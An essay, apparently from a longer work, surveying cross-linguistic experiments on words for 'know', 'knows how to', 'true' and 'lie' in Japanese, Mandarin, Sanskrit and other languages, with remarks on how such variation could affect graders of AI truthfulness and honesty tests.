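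That conclusion requires the verbs to differ in meaning, but the difference may instead lie in how people use them. Most earlier research on the pair dealt with their use in conversation. *Subjective and intersubjective uses of Japanese verbs of cognition in conversation* (2010) examined recordings of natural conversation and found that both verbs express a speaker's attitude and help to manage relations between speakers. A Japanese speaker who can't answer a question will often say *wakaranai* because *shiranai* can sound as if she doesn't care. Both replies may be true, but *wakaranai* is more polite. This kind of tact affects judgments about a character in a story less than remarks about oneself, but participants may still prefer one verb because it sounds more natural.

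### The dispute over *shiru*

Japanese would be a counterexample to the NSM claim if neither of its verbs *shiru* and *wakaru* meant exactly "know". Gian Marco Farese (2018) defended the claim in *Is KNOW a semantic universal?*, using examples from a large collection of Japanese texts and from contemporary Japanese literature. He concluded that *shiru* means exactly the same as "know" and is the only Japanese word for KNOW. He argued that *wakaru* has a more complex meaning. He defined it in both English and Japanese using *shiru*, and argued that *shiru* cannot be defined using *wakaru* in the same way.

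In the programme's terms, this asymmetry is good evidence about which of the two verbs is simpler, but the simpler word is not always the better translation. English speakers can explain "puppy" through "dog" but not "dog" through "puppy", which makes "dog" the simpler word, yet the French word *chiot* means "puppy". The asymmetry shows that *shiru* matches "know" only if "know" is equally simple, and someone who suspects that "know" has more in common with *wakaru* will not accept that.

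Mizumoto replied in the same journal, *Language Sciences*, with *A Plurality of KNOWs* (2021). He complained that Farese had not responded to the main part of his experimental data and had misrepresented another part. His complaint reflects a real difference between corpus studies and experiments. A corpus consists mostly of sentences about situations in which the writer had no trouble choosing a verb. It will rarely contain the same unusual situation described once with *shitte-iru* and once with *wakatte-iru*, as a vignette experiment does. But an experiment can't show which of two meanings is simpler, so Mizumoto's data don't refute Farese's definition of *wakaru*.

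If *shiru* and "know" mean exactly the same thing, Farese needs to explain why Japanese judgments with *shitte-iru* are further from English judgments than those with *wakatte-iru*. He could argue that "know" has a richer meaning in addition to KNOW, and that English speakers used that meaning when judging the stories. Machery and colleagues made a similar suggestion about the Bengali verb. English and Japanese would then still share the meaning KNOW, but *shiru* would match only one meaning of "know". Researchers could test this by rewording the English questions to exclude the richer meaning and checking whether the answers moved towards those for *shitte-iru*.

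### Verbs in Mandarin and Sanskrit

Mandarin divides up the uses of "know" differently. Kiyohide Arakawa and Mizumoto compared the Mandarin verbs *rènshi*, *zhīdào* and *liǎojiě* with their English and Japanese counterparts. They asked whether each verb describes a state or an event, whether speakers can use it in orders, and whether it combines with expressions such as "decide to". Hongladarom reports that none of the three Mandarin verbs fully corresponds to "know".

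*Rènshi* means being acquainted with people. *Liǎojiě* can take facts, as *zhīdào* does, but it implies deeper and more detailed knowledge, close to understanding, and in some contexts it means finding something out. A person who *liǎojiě* a colleague knows her character and history and can predict how she will behave. *Zhīdào* describes a state, as "know" does, but it suggests activity even less, so Mandarin speakers can't use it to say "Know yourself!" or "I decide to know", in the sense of deciding to know more about somebody.

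The Japanese verb *shiru* on its own describes the event of coming to know something, and its form *shitte-iru* describes the resulting state of knowing it. English "die" and "be dead" are related in the same way, so this pattern is no reason to think that Japanese speakers are less clear about who knows something.

Grammatical differences of this kind are therefore weak evidence about which cases a verb applies to. A verb that can't be used to give an order may still apply to exactly the people who know that it is raining. The contrast between *zhīdào* and *liǎojiě* is more relevant, because someone could have the superficial knowledge that the first verb describes without the depth that the second implies. But English speakers can make a similar distinction with "understand". The contrast would show that *zhīdào* and "know" differ only if Mandarin speakers refused to apply *zhīdào* to people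 who English speakers say know something, or applied it to people who English speakers say don't. On the stories about zebras and lottery tickets, Kim and Yuan's participants in Taiwan answered much like the Americans.

Sanskrit raises a more serious problem, because only one of its two candidates requires that what is known be true. Scholars usually translate "knowledge" as *jñāna*, but according to the philosopher Jonardon Ganeri it is closer to "cognition" and is not factive. *Pramā* is factive, but it describes an episode, something like hitting a target, while English speakers can say that a sleeping person knows her own address. So neither word would have all the properties that philosophers usually assign to "know". If a translator used *jñāna* in a question about whether somebody knows a falsehood, the answer could change from "no" to "yes" even if the person answering made no mistake.

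### How languages mark evidence

A language with no word for "justified" may still express part of that idea through its grammar. The linguists Lisa Matthewson and Jennifer Glougie studied evidentials, the parts of a language that indicate what kind of evidence a speaker has for a statement. In Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, and Nivaclé, spoken in Paraguay and Argentina, the grammar requires a speaker who says it is raining to indicate whether she saw the rain, worked it out or heard about it from somebody else.

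English speakers can choose whether to indicate what evidence they have for a claim. "It must be raining" suits someone who sees people coming in with wet umbrellas, but not someone standing in the rain. Matthewson and Glougie argue that "actually" indicates reliable evidence, while "supposedly" and "apparently" indicate that the speaker relied on reasoning or on a report she doesn't fully trust.

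Languages also seem to rank types of evidence similarly. According to Fassio and Gao, shared knowledge and personal experience, such as what a speaker has seen or remembers, generally count as more reliable than hearsay or what she has heard or felt. Inference from indirect evidence counts as least reliable. Matthewson and Glougie take this recurring order as initial evidence that people in different cultures think similarly about knowledge and justification.

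The order shows that speakers of many languages distinguish better evidence from worse, but it is weaker evidence of what verbs for knowing require. An evidential indicates the speaker's own grounds for a claim, while a knowledge attribution is often about another person. If Paul had told a colleague that his wife was in hospital, he could have correctly used the form for reports whether or not he knew she was there, because someone had told him so. An evidential doesn't guarantee truth either, since English speakers use "supposedly" for claims they think are false.

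Hongladarom suggests translating Gettier's paper into a language with obligatory evidentials to see which form a sentence such as "Smith knows that either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona" would take. A useful version of this experiment would compare Smith, who is right only by luck, with someone who had the same type of evidence but was right without luck. If speakers used the same evidential for both, it would mark where the information came from but not the luck that concerns philosophers.

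### One concept or several?

Defenders of a shared core, such as Wierzbicka and Farese, can accept that verbs for knowing differ in grammar and use. On their view, each language has a word for KNOW, and other verbs, such as *wakaru* and possibly *liǎojiě*, express KNOW with something added. For this to explain anything about knowledge attributions, they need to specify, before seeing an experiment's results, which judgments depend on KNOW and which depend on the additions. Otherwise, they could attribute any unexpected answer to an added meaning, and no survey could count against the core.

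In *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, Stich, Rose and Machery discuss a stronger version, that people are born with a core understanding of knowledge. They had cautiously proposed this themselves, but later thought it premature because researchers had tested so few cases other than Gettier cases. They cite a 2018 study by John Waterman and colleagues, in which drawing attention to a possible error, such as that a zebra might be a painted mule, affected the knowledge judgments of Americans and Chinese people more than those of Indians. Someone defending the innate core could say that the groups share a concept but differ in how seriously they take remote possibilities. To support this, they would have to measure how likely participants thought the error was, and show that the groups no longer differed when comparing participants who thought it equally likely.

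Waterman and his colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, called epistemic universalism, from such results. They hold that knowledge is a cultural universal whose details can vary, much as every society has some form of marriage but the forms differ. This fits the existing data well. But the details include verdicts on particular cases, so accepting this view means giving up the part of the Universality Thesis that an epistemologist working only in English needs.

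In *The Universal Core of Knowledge* (2015), Hannon argues that every natural language has a word that expresses the concept of knowledge, because every community needs a word for picking out reliable informants. This argument does not depend on the concept being inborn. But words with the same function can have different boundaries, just as two countries may both use a driving test to identify safe drivers and set different pass marks. The argument therefore supports the claim that languages agree on a difficult case only if a word that treated the case differently would do the job less well. Applying it to Japanese would also require showing which of the two Japanese verbs does this job, or that they share it.

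The philosopher John Turri looks for a common basis in biology. He argues that humans inherited a system for tracking what others know from other primates, as part of their social intelligence, and cites experiments on chimpanzees competing for food. This would explain why people everywhere keep track of who knows what. However, Hongladarom points out that we don't yet know whether the same system produces people's judgments about Gettier cases. A shared ability to notice that a rival hasn't seen the food also seems compatible with two verbs that divide up human knowledge differently.

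Mizumoto's pluralism is the view that different words express different concepts of knowledge. He thinks the two Japanese verbs correspond to views of knowledge that epistemologists have treated as rivals. If he is right, some of those epistemologists may have been describing different concepts rather than disagreeing about one. But he needs to show more than a difference in how the verbs are used. His results must hold up across many stories, and they must not come from politeness or from one verb sounding more natural. He also has to explain why both verbs express knowledge, since others might classify *wakatte-iru* as a verb for understanding.

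The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai and the linguist Chinfa Lien set a higher standard for disproving the Universality Thesis. They argue that someone would have to find a word, in Chinese for instance, that has no English equivalent and reveals something important about the relation between mind and world. They leave open whether such a word exists. This standard suits a debate about what knowledge is, but it is higher than the thesis requires. A systematic difference in factivity between two languages would make the thesis false for that pair, even if philosophers learned nothing new about the mind.

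Pluralism also implies that an English speaker and a Japanese speaker could give opposite verdicts on the same case and both be right. Mizumoto reported in KAKEN that, among the philosophers he invited to a conference on the subject, more than he expected doubted that this was possible. Their doubts came from the theory that a sentence's meaning consists of the conditions under which it is true. On that theory, if *shitte-iru* and "know" apply to different cases, sentences that use them differ in meaning, so the two speakers are answering different questions. A pluralist can agree that the meanings differ and still call *shitte-iru* a translation of "know", in the way that *syr* is a translation of "cheese".

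## Does "knows how to" mean the same in English and Japanese?

The largest reported difference between verbs for knowing concerns practical skills. In an experiment that Mizumoto published in 2024, participants read about Tom, who has never skied. Before a skiing trip, he spends a few days reading a beginners' book from cover to cover and repeatedly watching skiing videos. When asked whether Tom knows how to ski, 19% of English speakers said yes, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers.

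In another story from the same paper, a boy becomes a good singer through surgery, without learning anything about singing. Most English speakers said he knew how to sing well, and most Japanese speakers said he didn't. English speakers seem to connect knowing how to do something with being able to do it, while Japanese speakers seem to connect it with having learned how it is done.

### Saying "knows how to" in Japanese

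In *Knowing How in Japanese*, Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto identify four constructions that Japanese speakers might use where English speakers say "Hana knows how to swim".

| Japanese | Word for word | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Hana-wa doo oyogu ka shitte-iru* | Hana how swim knows | Hana knows how to swim |
| *Hana-wa doo sureba oyogeru ka shitte-iru* | Hana how if-do can-swim knows | Hana knows what to do in order to swim |
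| *Hana-wa doo oyogeba ii ka shitte-iru* | Hana how if-swim good knows | Hana knows what she's supposed to do when swimming |
| *Hana-wa oyogi-kata-o shitte-iru* | Hana swim-way knows | Hana knows a way to swim |

The top sentence, the "how" wording, is closest to the English in structure. The bottom sentence, the "way" wording, has no word for "how", but translators sometimes use it for "knows how to". The experiments used only these two wordings.

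Izumi and colleagues argue that all four constructions are about how a person ought to do something, whereas the English phrase is typically about what a person can do. They start from the philosopher Jason Stanley's analysis of English, in which "Hana knows how to swim" means that there is a way of swimming that Hana knows she can use. The Japanese sentences have the same structure, but with "should" in place of "can". This "should" need not be moral, and usually refers to what someone has to do to reach a goal, such as staying afloat.

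Their evidence comes partly from changing the wording of the Japanese sentence. Adding *beki*, "ought", to the "how" wording gives a normal sentence and seems only to make the meaning explicit. Changing *oyogu*, "swim", to *oyogeru*, "can swim", makes the same sentence unacceptable or nearly so. The contrast also appears with "where". In English, "Taro knows where to buy petrol" is true if Taro knows of one place that sells it. The plainest Japanese counterpart most naturally means that he knows where he should buy it, for instance because it is cheaper there. To say only that he knows a place where he can buy it, a Japanese speaker has to use the verb form that means "can buy".

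English speakers sometimes separate the knowledge from the ability. Stanley discusses an eight-year-old who always watches his father lift 200 pounds off the floor. In a sense, the boy knows how to lift 200 pounds, although he is far too weak to do it. Izumi and colleagues accept this, but they find that English allows it only with certain verbs and in certain situations. If all Hana has done is read three books about skiing, it sounds odd to say that she knows how to ski but can't. The three authors hear nothing odd in the equivalent Japanese sentence, whether it is about lifting, swimming or skiing.

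Linguists often rely on their own judgments about their native language, but these three researchers had a theory to defend, so they asked ordinary speakers.

### Sentences that sound wrong

Their survey, which Mizumoto summarises, had 75 English-speaking participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and 149 Japanese undergraduates. About half of the students read the "how" wording and the rest read the "way" wording. Everyone marked which of 16 sentences sounded unnatural. Four described people who claim to know how to do something they can't do.

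| The speaker knows how to do this but can't | English | Japanese, "how" wording | Japanese, "way" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim, having read a book about it | 63% | 16% | 3% |
| Wiggle their ears, having heard how | 76% | 19% | 12% |
| Spell "silhouette" | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Solve a puzzle, having read the solution | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |

The percentages are the share of speakers who found each sentence unnatural. Most English speakers found "I know how to swim, though I can't swim" unnatural, but few Japanese speakers did.

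The spelling and puzzle sentences were controls. Someone who knows which letters go in which order can normally spell the word, so saying that a person has this knowledge but can't spell the word should sound wrong in either language. The three groups did not differ significantly on either control. If the Japanese students had been reluctant to criticise sentences, or hadn't noticed contradictions, they would have accepted the spelling sentence more often than the English speakers did.

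The survey also tested the reverse pattern, with sentences such as "I can swim, though I don't know how to swim". At least about 60% of the Japanese participants found each sentence of this type unnatural, although they should have had little trouble with them if physical ability and knowledge-how were quite separate in Japanese. The figures for swimming and ear-wiggling were still clearly lower than for spelling, as the researchers had predicted, but the results were much less striking than those in the table. One plausible reason is that almost everyone who can swim has also learned how one is supposed to do it, so it is strange for a swimmer to deny having that knowledge. A fair test needs a character who has an ability without having learned anything.

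Another reason to move from sentences to stories was that speakers often convey more than their words mean. A man who says "I have two children" suggests that he doesn't have three, although his statement would be strictly true if he did. Philosophers call this a conversational implicature. Perhaps "I know how to swim" means the same in both languages, but an English speaker who says it also suggests that she can swim. If she added that she couldn't, she would sound odd, even if both statements were true. Some philosophers explain the link between English "know how" and ability in this way. Asking participants whether a character in a story knows how to do something reduces the problem, since nobody in the story is making a claim about herself.

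### Tom skis and Ken sings

The three researchers did this in a 2020 study with eight stories, including Tom's. They also told participants about Ken, a schoolboy who sings out of tune and is so embarrassed when people laugh at him that he almost hates music. While Ken is asleep, a surgeon hired by his father performs an operation that makes him a good singer, and nobody tells him. Later he reluctantly takes his turn at karaoke, is surprised to find that he sings perfectly, and concludes that he is now good at singing. Does Ken know how to sing well?

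Tom has instructions for skiing but can't ski, while Ken can sing well but has no instructions for it. If the Japanese phrase is about how one ought to do something, Japanese speakers should say that Tom knows how to ski and that Ken doesn't know how to sing well. If the English phrase is about ability, English speakers should say the opposite.

Mizumoto repeated both cases in 2024. He removed the last sentence of Tom's story, which said that Tom was athletic and good at sports, because it might have led some participants to assume that Tom would manage on the slopes. Each participant now read one story and answered yes or no. He recruited the English speakers on Mechanical Turk and the Japanese speakers on Lancers, a similar Japanese site, and excluded non-native speakers. Two professional bilingual translators independently compared the English and Japanese versions, and he revised Ken's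 story slightly as a result. In the Japanese versions, Tom became Ichiro and Ken became Shirou.

| Story | English speakers who said he knows how | Japanese speakers who said he knows how | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, 2020 | 18% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Tom, 2024 | 19% of 99 | 68% of 108 | 0.49 |
| Ken, 2020 | 70% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Ken, 2024 | 79% of 98 | 17% of 103 | 0.62 |

The effect size is 0 if the answers do not depend on language, and 1 if everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. By convention, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The Japanese figures are for *shitte-iru*. The other everyday verb for knowing, *wakatte-iru*, gives different results in some stories about knowing facts, but here the results were almost the same (67% for Tom and 16% for Ken in 2024).

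The gap between English and Japanese speakers was 49 percentage points for Tom and 62 for Ken, compared with 37 points between Americans and Bengali speakers on the plain question in the Paul Jones study. The majority answer changed with the language in both stories, as it had in that study. Mizumoto considers the differences so large that they look like a disagreement about what is true rather than a matter of degree. Still, about a third of the Japanese participants denied that Tom knew how to ski, and about a fifth of the English speakers denied that Ken knew how to sing well. A difference in meaning between the phrases would explain why the majorities differ, but not why these participants disagreed with the majority in their own language.

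English speakers' answers don't depend on ability alone either. In 2020, researchers asked some English speakers about Ken just after the operation, before he had sung. Only 40% said he knew how to sing well, compared with 70% of those asked about him after his success at karaoke, though he could sing equally well at both times. The researchers concluded that for English speakers, knowing how to do something requires believing that you can do it. They suggested that for Japanese speakers, it instead requires having a correct description of what to do.

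That suggestion is simpler than the claim that Japanese speakers are thinking about how one *ought* to act. The examples of Tom and Ken fit both explanations, because the method in Tom's book is presumably both a way to ski and the recommended way. A better test would use someone who has learned a method that works but that no instructor would recommend. If the "ought" account is right, Japanese speakers should hesitate to say that this person knows how to ski.

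### Why the direction of the differences matters

A bias that pushes every answer in the same direction cannot produce both results. If Japanese participants had a general tendency to answer yes, more of them would have said yes about both Tom and Ken, but far fewer said yes about Ken. A stricter attitude to knowledge in general would have lowered both figures, but more of them said yes about Tom.

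Mizumoto uses the same reasoning against implicatures, which are what a sentence suggests beyond its literal meaning. An implicature can lead people to reject a true sentence, but it gives them no reason to accept a false one. If "knows how to" literally meant only that someone has learned the method, English speakers might have rejected it for Tom because it suggests that he can ski, but they should also have rejected it for Ken, who never learned a method. If it literally meant only that someone has the ability, Japanese speakers might have rejected it for Ken because it suggests that he had lessons, but they should also have rejected it for Tom, who can't ski. Mizumoto doesn't rule out implicatures completely, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that two separate ones each had such a large effect.

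English speakers might loosely use "knows how to" to mean "can", as in "she really knows how to sing". This might explain more than an implicature would, since it would lead them to say both no about Tom and yes about Ken. But it would not explain why they gave different answers about Ken before and after he sang. And if most speakers answer a direct question according to this use, it is hard to say why it should not count as one of the phrase's meanings.

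### Other explanations

The English and Japanese speakers also differed in age and gender. In Tom's case, the English speakers were 39 on average and 44% were men, while the Japanese speakers were 45 on average and 70% were men. In Ken's case, the average ages were 35 and 45. In the sentence survey, all the Japanese participants were undergraduates, although the researchers report that age did not predict the English speakers' answers. It is hard to see why men or older people would judge Tom more generously and Ken more strictly. But the groups were small enough that matching them on age and gender would have been simple and would have removed the doubt.

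A more serious alternative is that the difference is cultural, and people in Japan have different beliefs about skills rather than a phrase with a different meaning. For example, they might think that anyone who studies a skiing book carefully will be able to ski. But in a separate, unpublished study, Mizumoto found that most Japanese participants did not think such a person had the ability. That belief would not explain the answers about Ken either. The attitude that proper instruction matters more than results could explain both cases, but it might also have affected the answers about spelling and puzzles, which were similar in the two languages. Mizumoto says he knows of no research that predicts such a large difference in how the two cultures connect knowledge with ability, and he argues that others should accept a difference in meaning until they have specific evidence against it.

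However, the absence of earlier research is weak evidence, because nobody would expect to find any on such a narrow question. In all of these experiments, the English and Japanese speakers also lived in different countries, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of language from that of country. To help separate them, researchers could ask bilingual people about Tom in English and, some weeks later, about another beginner in Japanese, with half starting in Japanese. If the answers changed with the language, cultural background could not be the whole explanation, because each person would have the same background both times. If they stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, since bilinguals may carry habits from one language into the other. None of the experiments described here used this design. It would also be useful to test English speakers who live in Japan,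 or Japanese speakers who have lived abroad for a long time.

The wording may also have affected the answers. The 2024 question about Tom used the "way" wording, so the Japanese participants were asked, more or less literally, whether he knew the way of skiing. English speakers might also have said yes more often if asked whether Tom knew the way to ski, or how one skis. The wording can't be the main explanation, because 58% of the Japanese speakers still said yes in the 2020 study, which used the "how" wording. But it could account for some of the increase to 68%.

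David Boylan argues in *Knowing How is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (2024) that English sentences about knowing how have two readings, only one of which entails ability. The other reading may be close to what the Japanese constructions mean, and some of the 19% who said yes about Tom may have had it in mind. If so, the two languages share one meaning, and English has a second that Japanese expresses in another way. Mizumoto accepts that English has a reading without ability, but claims that the reading English speakers chose for Tom and Ken does not seem to be available in Japanese. A survey could test for a shared meaning with a different English wording, by asking English speakers whether Tom knows what a person is supposed to do to ski. If the share who said yes rose to about the Japanese level, the difference between the languages would lie in the range of meanings each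 phrase has.

Ordinary Japanese usage is consistent with this. According to Izumi and colleagues, a Japanese speaker who wants to say that Hana has the skill of swimming would probably just say that she can swim. They searched the web and found virtually no natural Japanese examples of "knows how to swim", though speakers do talk about knowing how to write something. Mizumoto mentions a similar pattern in dictionaries. German–English dictionaries list "know" as one meaning of *können*, which usually means "can", but the German–Japanese dictionary he consulted lists only words for "can".

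These facts support the claim that the Japanese constructions don't express physical skill. They also mean that participants were judging sentences they would seldom use themselves, and people may be less sure how to apply an unfamiliar phrase. But about five in six participants answered no about Ken, whereas guessing would have produced a nearly even split.

The studies used few cases. The Tom and Ken stories each involve one physical skill, and the sentence survey adds swimming and ear-wiggling. Answers about Gettier cases varied so much from story to story that two stories would have given a poor picture of any language, and the same might be true here. The 2024 experiments also had no control versions, such as one in which Tom had taken lessons and could ski, so we can't tell how far each group's answers fell when the ability was missing.

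All these results come from Mizumoto and his two colleagues, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement and its philosophical problems*, a report on his research grant, Mizumoto (2023) wrote that English-speaking specialists on know-how did not yet seem to have taken the earlier findings seriously. He expected that to change once he published more decisive data.

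On the present evidence, the best single explanation is that the English and Japanese phrases differ in meaning. This accounts for both directions, both verbs and the agreement on the controls, while each rival explanation accounts for only some of these. Mizumoto calls the results strong evidence against the Universality Thesis for knowledge-how. But the thesis refers to "most or all" languages, so a single exception shows only that it does not hold for all of them. He suggests that one such language makes it reasonable to expect many others among the world's 7,000 or so, but researchers have yet to test this.

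### One story or many

In the 2020 study, each participant read several stories, and Mizumoto worried that the contrast between the stories had exaggerated the differences between English and Japanese. When he showed each person only one story, the gap grew from 40 points to 49 for Tom and from 48 to 62 for Ken. He concluded that presenting many vignettes together reduces real effects, perhaps because it weakens people's intuitions, and he criticised large studies for using this format. If he is right, some of the agreement those studies found between languages could be a product of their design.

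His own data don't establish this. Between 2020 and 2024 he also changed both stories, the form of the question and the Japanese wording of the question about Tom, and he recruited new participants. With groups of roughly a hundred people or fewer, increases of 9 and 14 points could easily be due to chance. To isolate the effect of the design, he would have to give some participants a story on its own and others the same story among several, with everything else unchanged.

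The large replication by Hall and colleagues comes closer to that test. Its effect of luck was almost as large among people reading their first story as in the full results. A longer series of stories might weaken such an effect, especially if participants got tired or tried to make their answers consistent. That is a reason to repeat important comparisons with one story per person, but not to assume that every large study has missed a difference between languages.

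### Is knowledge-how a kind of propositional knowledge?

Intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The modern debate began in the 1940s with Gilbert Ryle, who rejected intellectualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his most famous objection was that it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose doing something intelligently required considering a proposition first. Considering that proposition can also be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require considering another proposition, and so on without end.

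Stanley defends intellectualism partly by pointing to English grammar. "Hana knows how to swim" has the same structure as "Hana knows where to buy an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to buy a newspaper means knowing the fact that one can buy it at a certain place. By analogy, knowing how to swim means knowing that one can swim in a certain way. The Japanese wording with "how" has a similar structure but doesn't seem to describe the skill of swimming. Comparing the grammar of the two languages can't show what that skill is unless their sentences are about the same thing.

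Mizumoto sets out several conclusions that philosophers might draw, without endorsing any of them. Intellectualists could argue that Japanese usage shows what is essential to knowledge-how. Most Japanese speakers say that Tom, who has only learned facts from a book, knows how to ski, so the connection between knowing how and being able would be a peculiarity of English and similar languages. Their opponents could reply that the debate was always about the skill itself. If Japanese speakers don't describe that skill as knowledge of any kind, there is less reason to think it must be knowledge of facts.

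The intellectualist argument uses only half of the results. It removes ability from the shared core of knowledge-how because Japanese speakers don't require it. The same reasoning would also remove instruction, since most English speakers say that Ken knows how to sing well although he has never learned any facts about technique. An intellectualist could answer that Ken did learn a fact when he sang, which is that he can sing well in *this* way. That would explain why English speakers were more willing to say he knew how after his performance than before it. But most Japanese speakers still said that he didn't know how, so such a fact was not enough for them.

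## Do "true" and other words that tests rely on vary as well?

In a truthfulness test, a person or another model judges whether a model's answers are "true", or applies the translation of that word. If "true" and its translation apply to different statements, the same answer could pass in one language and fail in another, even when the graders agree on the facts. People who check a model's output for lies, bad intentions or offensive remarks rely on the words for those things in the same way.

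Mizumoto thinks truth is the concept that philosophers would find hardest to accept as varying between languages. One reason may be that they need it to describe all the other differences. In the case of the refrigerator with a tub of cottage cheese, the English sentence is true and its Russian translation is false, but that description uses the English word "true" to judge sentences in both languages. If Russian speakers applied their own word for "true" differently, they might describe the case differently, and there would be no neutral word for deciding which description was right.

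Mizumoto connects this to the philosopher John MacFarlane's theory that a statement's truth can depend on the situation of the person assessing it as well as that of the person who made it. Mizumoto argues that the assessor's language could matter in the same way, so that exactly the same proposition might be true when assessed in one language and not in another. That would be stranger than the cheese example, where the two sentences mean different things.

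### Accurate but offensive remarks

Suppose a man says of a colleague who is good at maths, "She's a woman, but she's good at maths." Philosophers usually hold that replacing "but" with "and" doesn't change whether a sentence is true. On this view his remark is true, even though "but" suggests an insulting contrast between being a woman and being good at maths.

*A prolegomenon to the empirical cross-linguistic study of truth* (Mizumoto, 2022) compares how English and Japanese speakers judge utterances that contain a contrastive word like "but". The English speakers judged whether the utterance "is true" or "is correct". The Japanese speakers judged it using two expressions for "is true", *shin de aru* and *hontō de aru*, and *tadashii*, the counterpart of "is correct". A morally or politically objectionable element in the utterance strongly affected how Japanese speakers used the truth expressions,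 but not how English speakers used "is true". The large difference between the languages disappeared when Mizumoto used a different vignette. In his grant report, he wrote that large differences appeared only in morally or politically problematic contexts.

So these results aren't evidence that Japanese speakers have a stricter or looser idea of truth in general. The difference may come from the word "but" rather than "true". Perhaps Japanese speakers treat the insulting contrast as part of what the man stated, while English speakers treat it as something he only hinted at.

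Mizumoto (2024), in *The linguistic diversity of truth and correctness judgments*, gives some evidence against this. He found the same effect on Japanese judgments of correctness when the utterance contained a pejorative, a word that insults the people it refers to. He also found that a moral or political element could affect Japanese judgments of truth and correctness even in simple utterances with neither a pejorative nor a contrastive word. No single problematic word can explain that last result, although people may still disagree about how much a simple sentence implies.

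He offers three hypotheses and does not choose between them. According to the semantic hypothesis, the Japanese expressions differ in meaning from the English ones, so a remark's offensiveness can count against calling it true. According to the pragmatic hypothesis, the meanings are the same, but people avoid calling an offensive remark *hontō* because they would seem to approve of it. According to the error theory, a moral reaction distorts people's judgment, and some of their answers are wrong by the standards of their own language.

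Mizumoto had earlier favoured the semantic hypothesis because of variation within one language, which he called "intra-linguistic variance". If the same community treats two words for truth differently, its attitude to offensive speech can't be the whole explanation, since that attitude stays the same. But the pragmatic hypothesis could still be right, because one of the two words might sound more like an endorsement than the other. *Tadashii* can also mean "morally right" as well as "accurate", so someone who denies that a sexist remark is *tadashii* may have the moral meaning in mind. This could explain some of the answers about correctness, but not those about *shin de aru* or *hontō de aru*.

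The evidence that "true" varies between languages is weaker than the evidence for "knows how to", where English and Japanese speakers differed in opposite directions in two stories. Mizumoto and colleagues include truth only as a possibility in their list of concepts on which English and Japanese speakers differ. Even if "true" does vary, most items on a truthfulness test would be unaffected, because questions about capital cities and boiling points contain nothing objectionable. The items to check are those about sex, race, religion or politics, where an accurate answer can also offend.

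### True from Maria's point of view

Judgments about truth also vary for a reason unrelated to offence. In a story by the philosophers Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun, Peter and Maria are about to go to a party, and Peter asks whether Tom is there. Maria says he is, because Tom had told her he would be. When they arrive, they find that Tom changed his plans and isn't there. Was Maria's answer true or false?

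Most philosophers would say Maria's answer was false, because it did not match the facts. But across several such stories, about half of Reuter and Brun's English-speaking participants said "true". They may have meant that the answer fitted what Maria had good reason to believe.

About 80 native speakers each of English, German and Mandarin Chinese later read this story and another with the same structure, in which Jennifer repeats a wrong chemical formula for sugar that her father told her.

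| Language | Participants | Called Maria's answer true | Called Jennifer's answer true | Called only Maria's answer true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 46.8% | 12.7% | 36.7% |
| German | 80 | 51.3% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72.2% | 30.4% | 46.8% |

As the last column shows, between a third and a half of each group called Maria's answer true and Jennifer's false, though both women were wrong about a matter of fact and had relied on someone else's word. The division over Maria therefore cannot be fully explained by two types of people, one using "true" for what matches the facts and the other for what fits the speaker's beliefs, because each person would then have judged the two answers alike. One difference between the cases is that Tom was the best possible source on his own plans, while Jennifer's father may have known little chemistry.

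The gap between the two stories was similar in all three languages (34 points in English, 39 in German and 42 in Mandarin). But Mandarin speakers said "true" more often than English speakers in both stories, by 25 points for Maria and 18 for Jennifer. Chance would not easily produce either difference in groups of this size. The differences don't establish that the concepts differ, because Mandarin has several expressions for "true", some closer to "real" or "correct", and the participants saw only one. The Mandarin text was also a machine translation corrected by a Chinese university teacher.

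In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter interpret the English findings as evidence that, for some speakers, truth depends on the point of view of the person who made the statement. In *One "True" Meaning*, Mankowitz checks claims of this kind against the tests linguists use to detect different meanings. She concludes that there is currently no evidence that "true" has more than one meaning, and that there is unlikely to be any.

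"Bank" shows how a test of this kind works. It can mean a lender or the side of a river, but nobody who had visited one of each would say "I visited two banks", except as a joke. If "true" had two meanings, a similar sentence about two statements should sound just as odd when one matches the facts and the other was merely reasonable when Maria made it. The party story includes no such test. It shows that many people call a false statement true, but they might be confusing the question with a related one, such as whether Maria was sincere. Reuter and Brun tested several such possibilities and found little sign that participants had answered a different question, which makes confusion less likely but doesn't replace the linguistic tests.

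Someone marking a model's answers could face the same choice as these participants. Suppose a model says that a museum is open on Mondays, as the museum's website states, but the website is out of date. A marker who sees the website might call the answer true, while one who has found the museum closed on a Monday might call it false. In any of the three languages, asking markers "whether the answer matches the facts" would make this disagreement less likely than asking whether it is "true".

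### Lies

English speakers, at least, use the word "lie" to distinguish deliberate deceit from a mistake like Maria's. In a 1981 experiment, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief most influenced whether people called the statement a lie, and whether it was false mattered least. On this evidence, few English speakers would say that Maria lied.

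The meaning of "lie" may vary. The anthropologist Eve Danziger reported in 2010 that Mopan Maya speakers in Belize call a false statement *tus*, the word usually translated as "lie", even if the speaker believed it. If so, and Maria said something false that she believed, the question "Did Maria lie?" would have different correct answers in English and Mopan. This would matter for a test of honesty, because a model that states a falsehood through ignorance would count as lying in Mopan but not in English. A translator could avoid the problem by asking whether Maria said something she believed was false, as long as Mopan speakers understood the longer question in the same way as English speakers.

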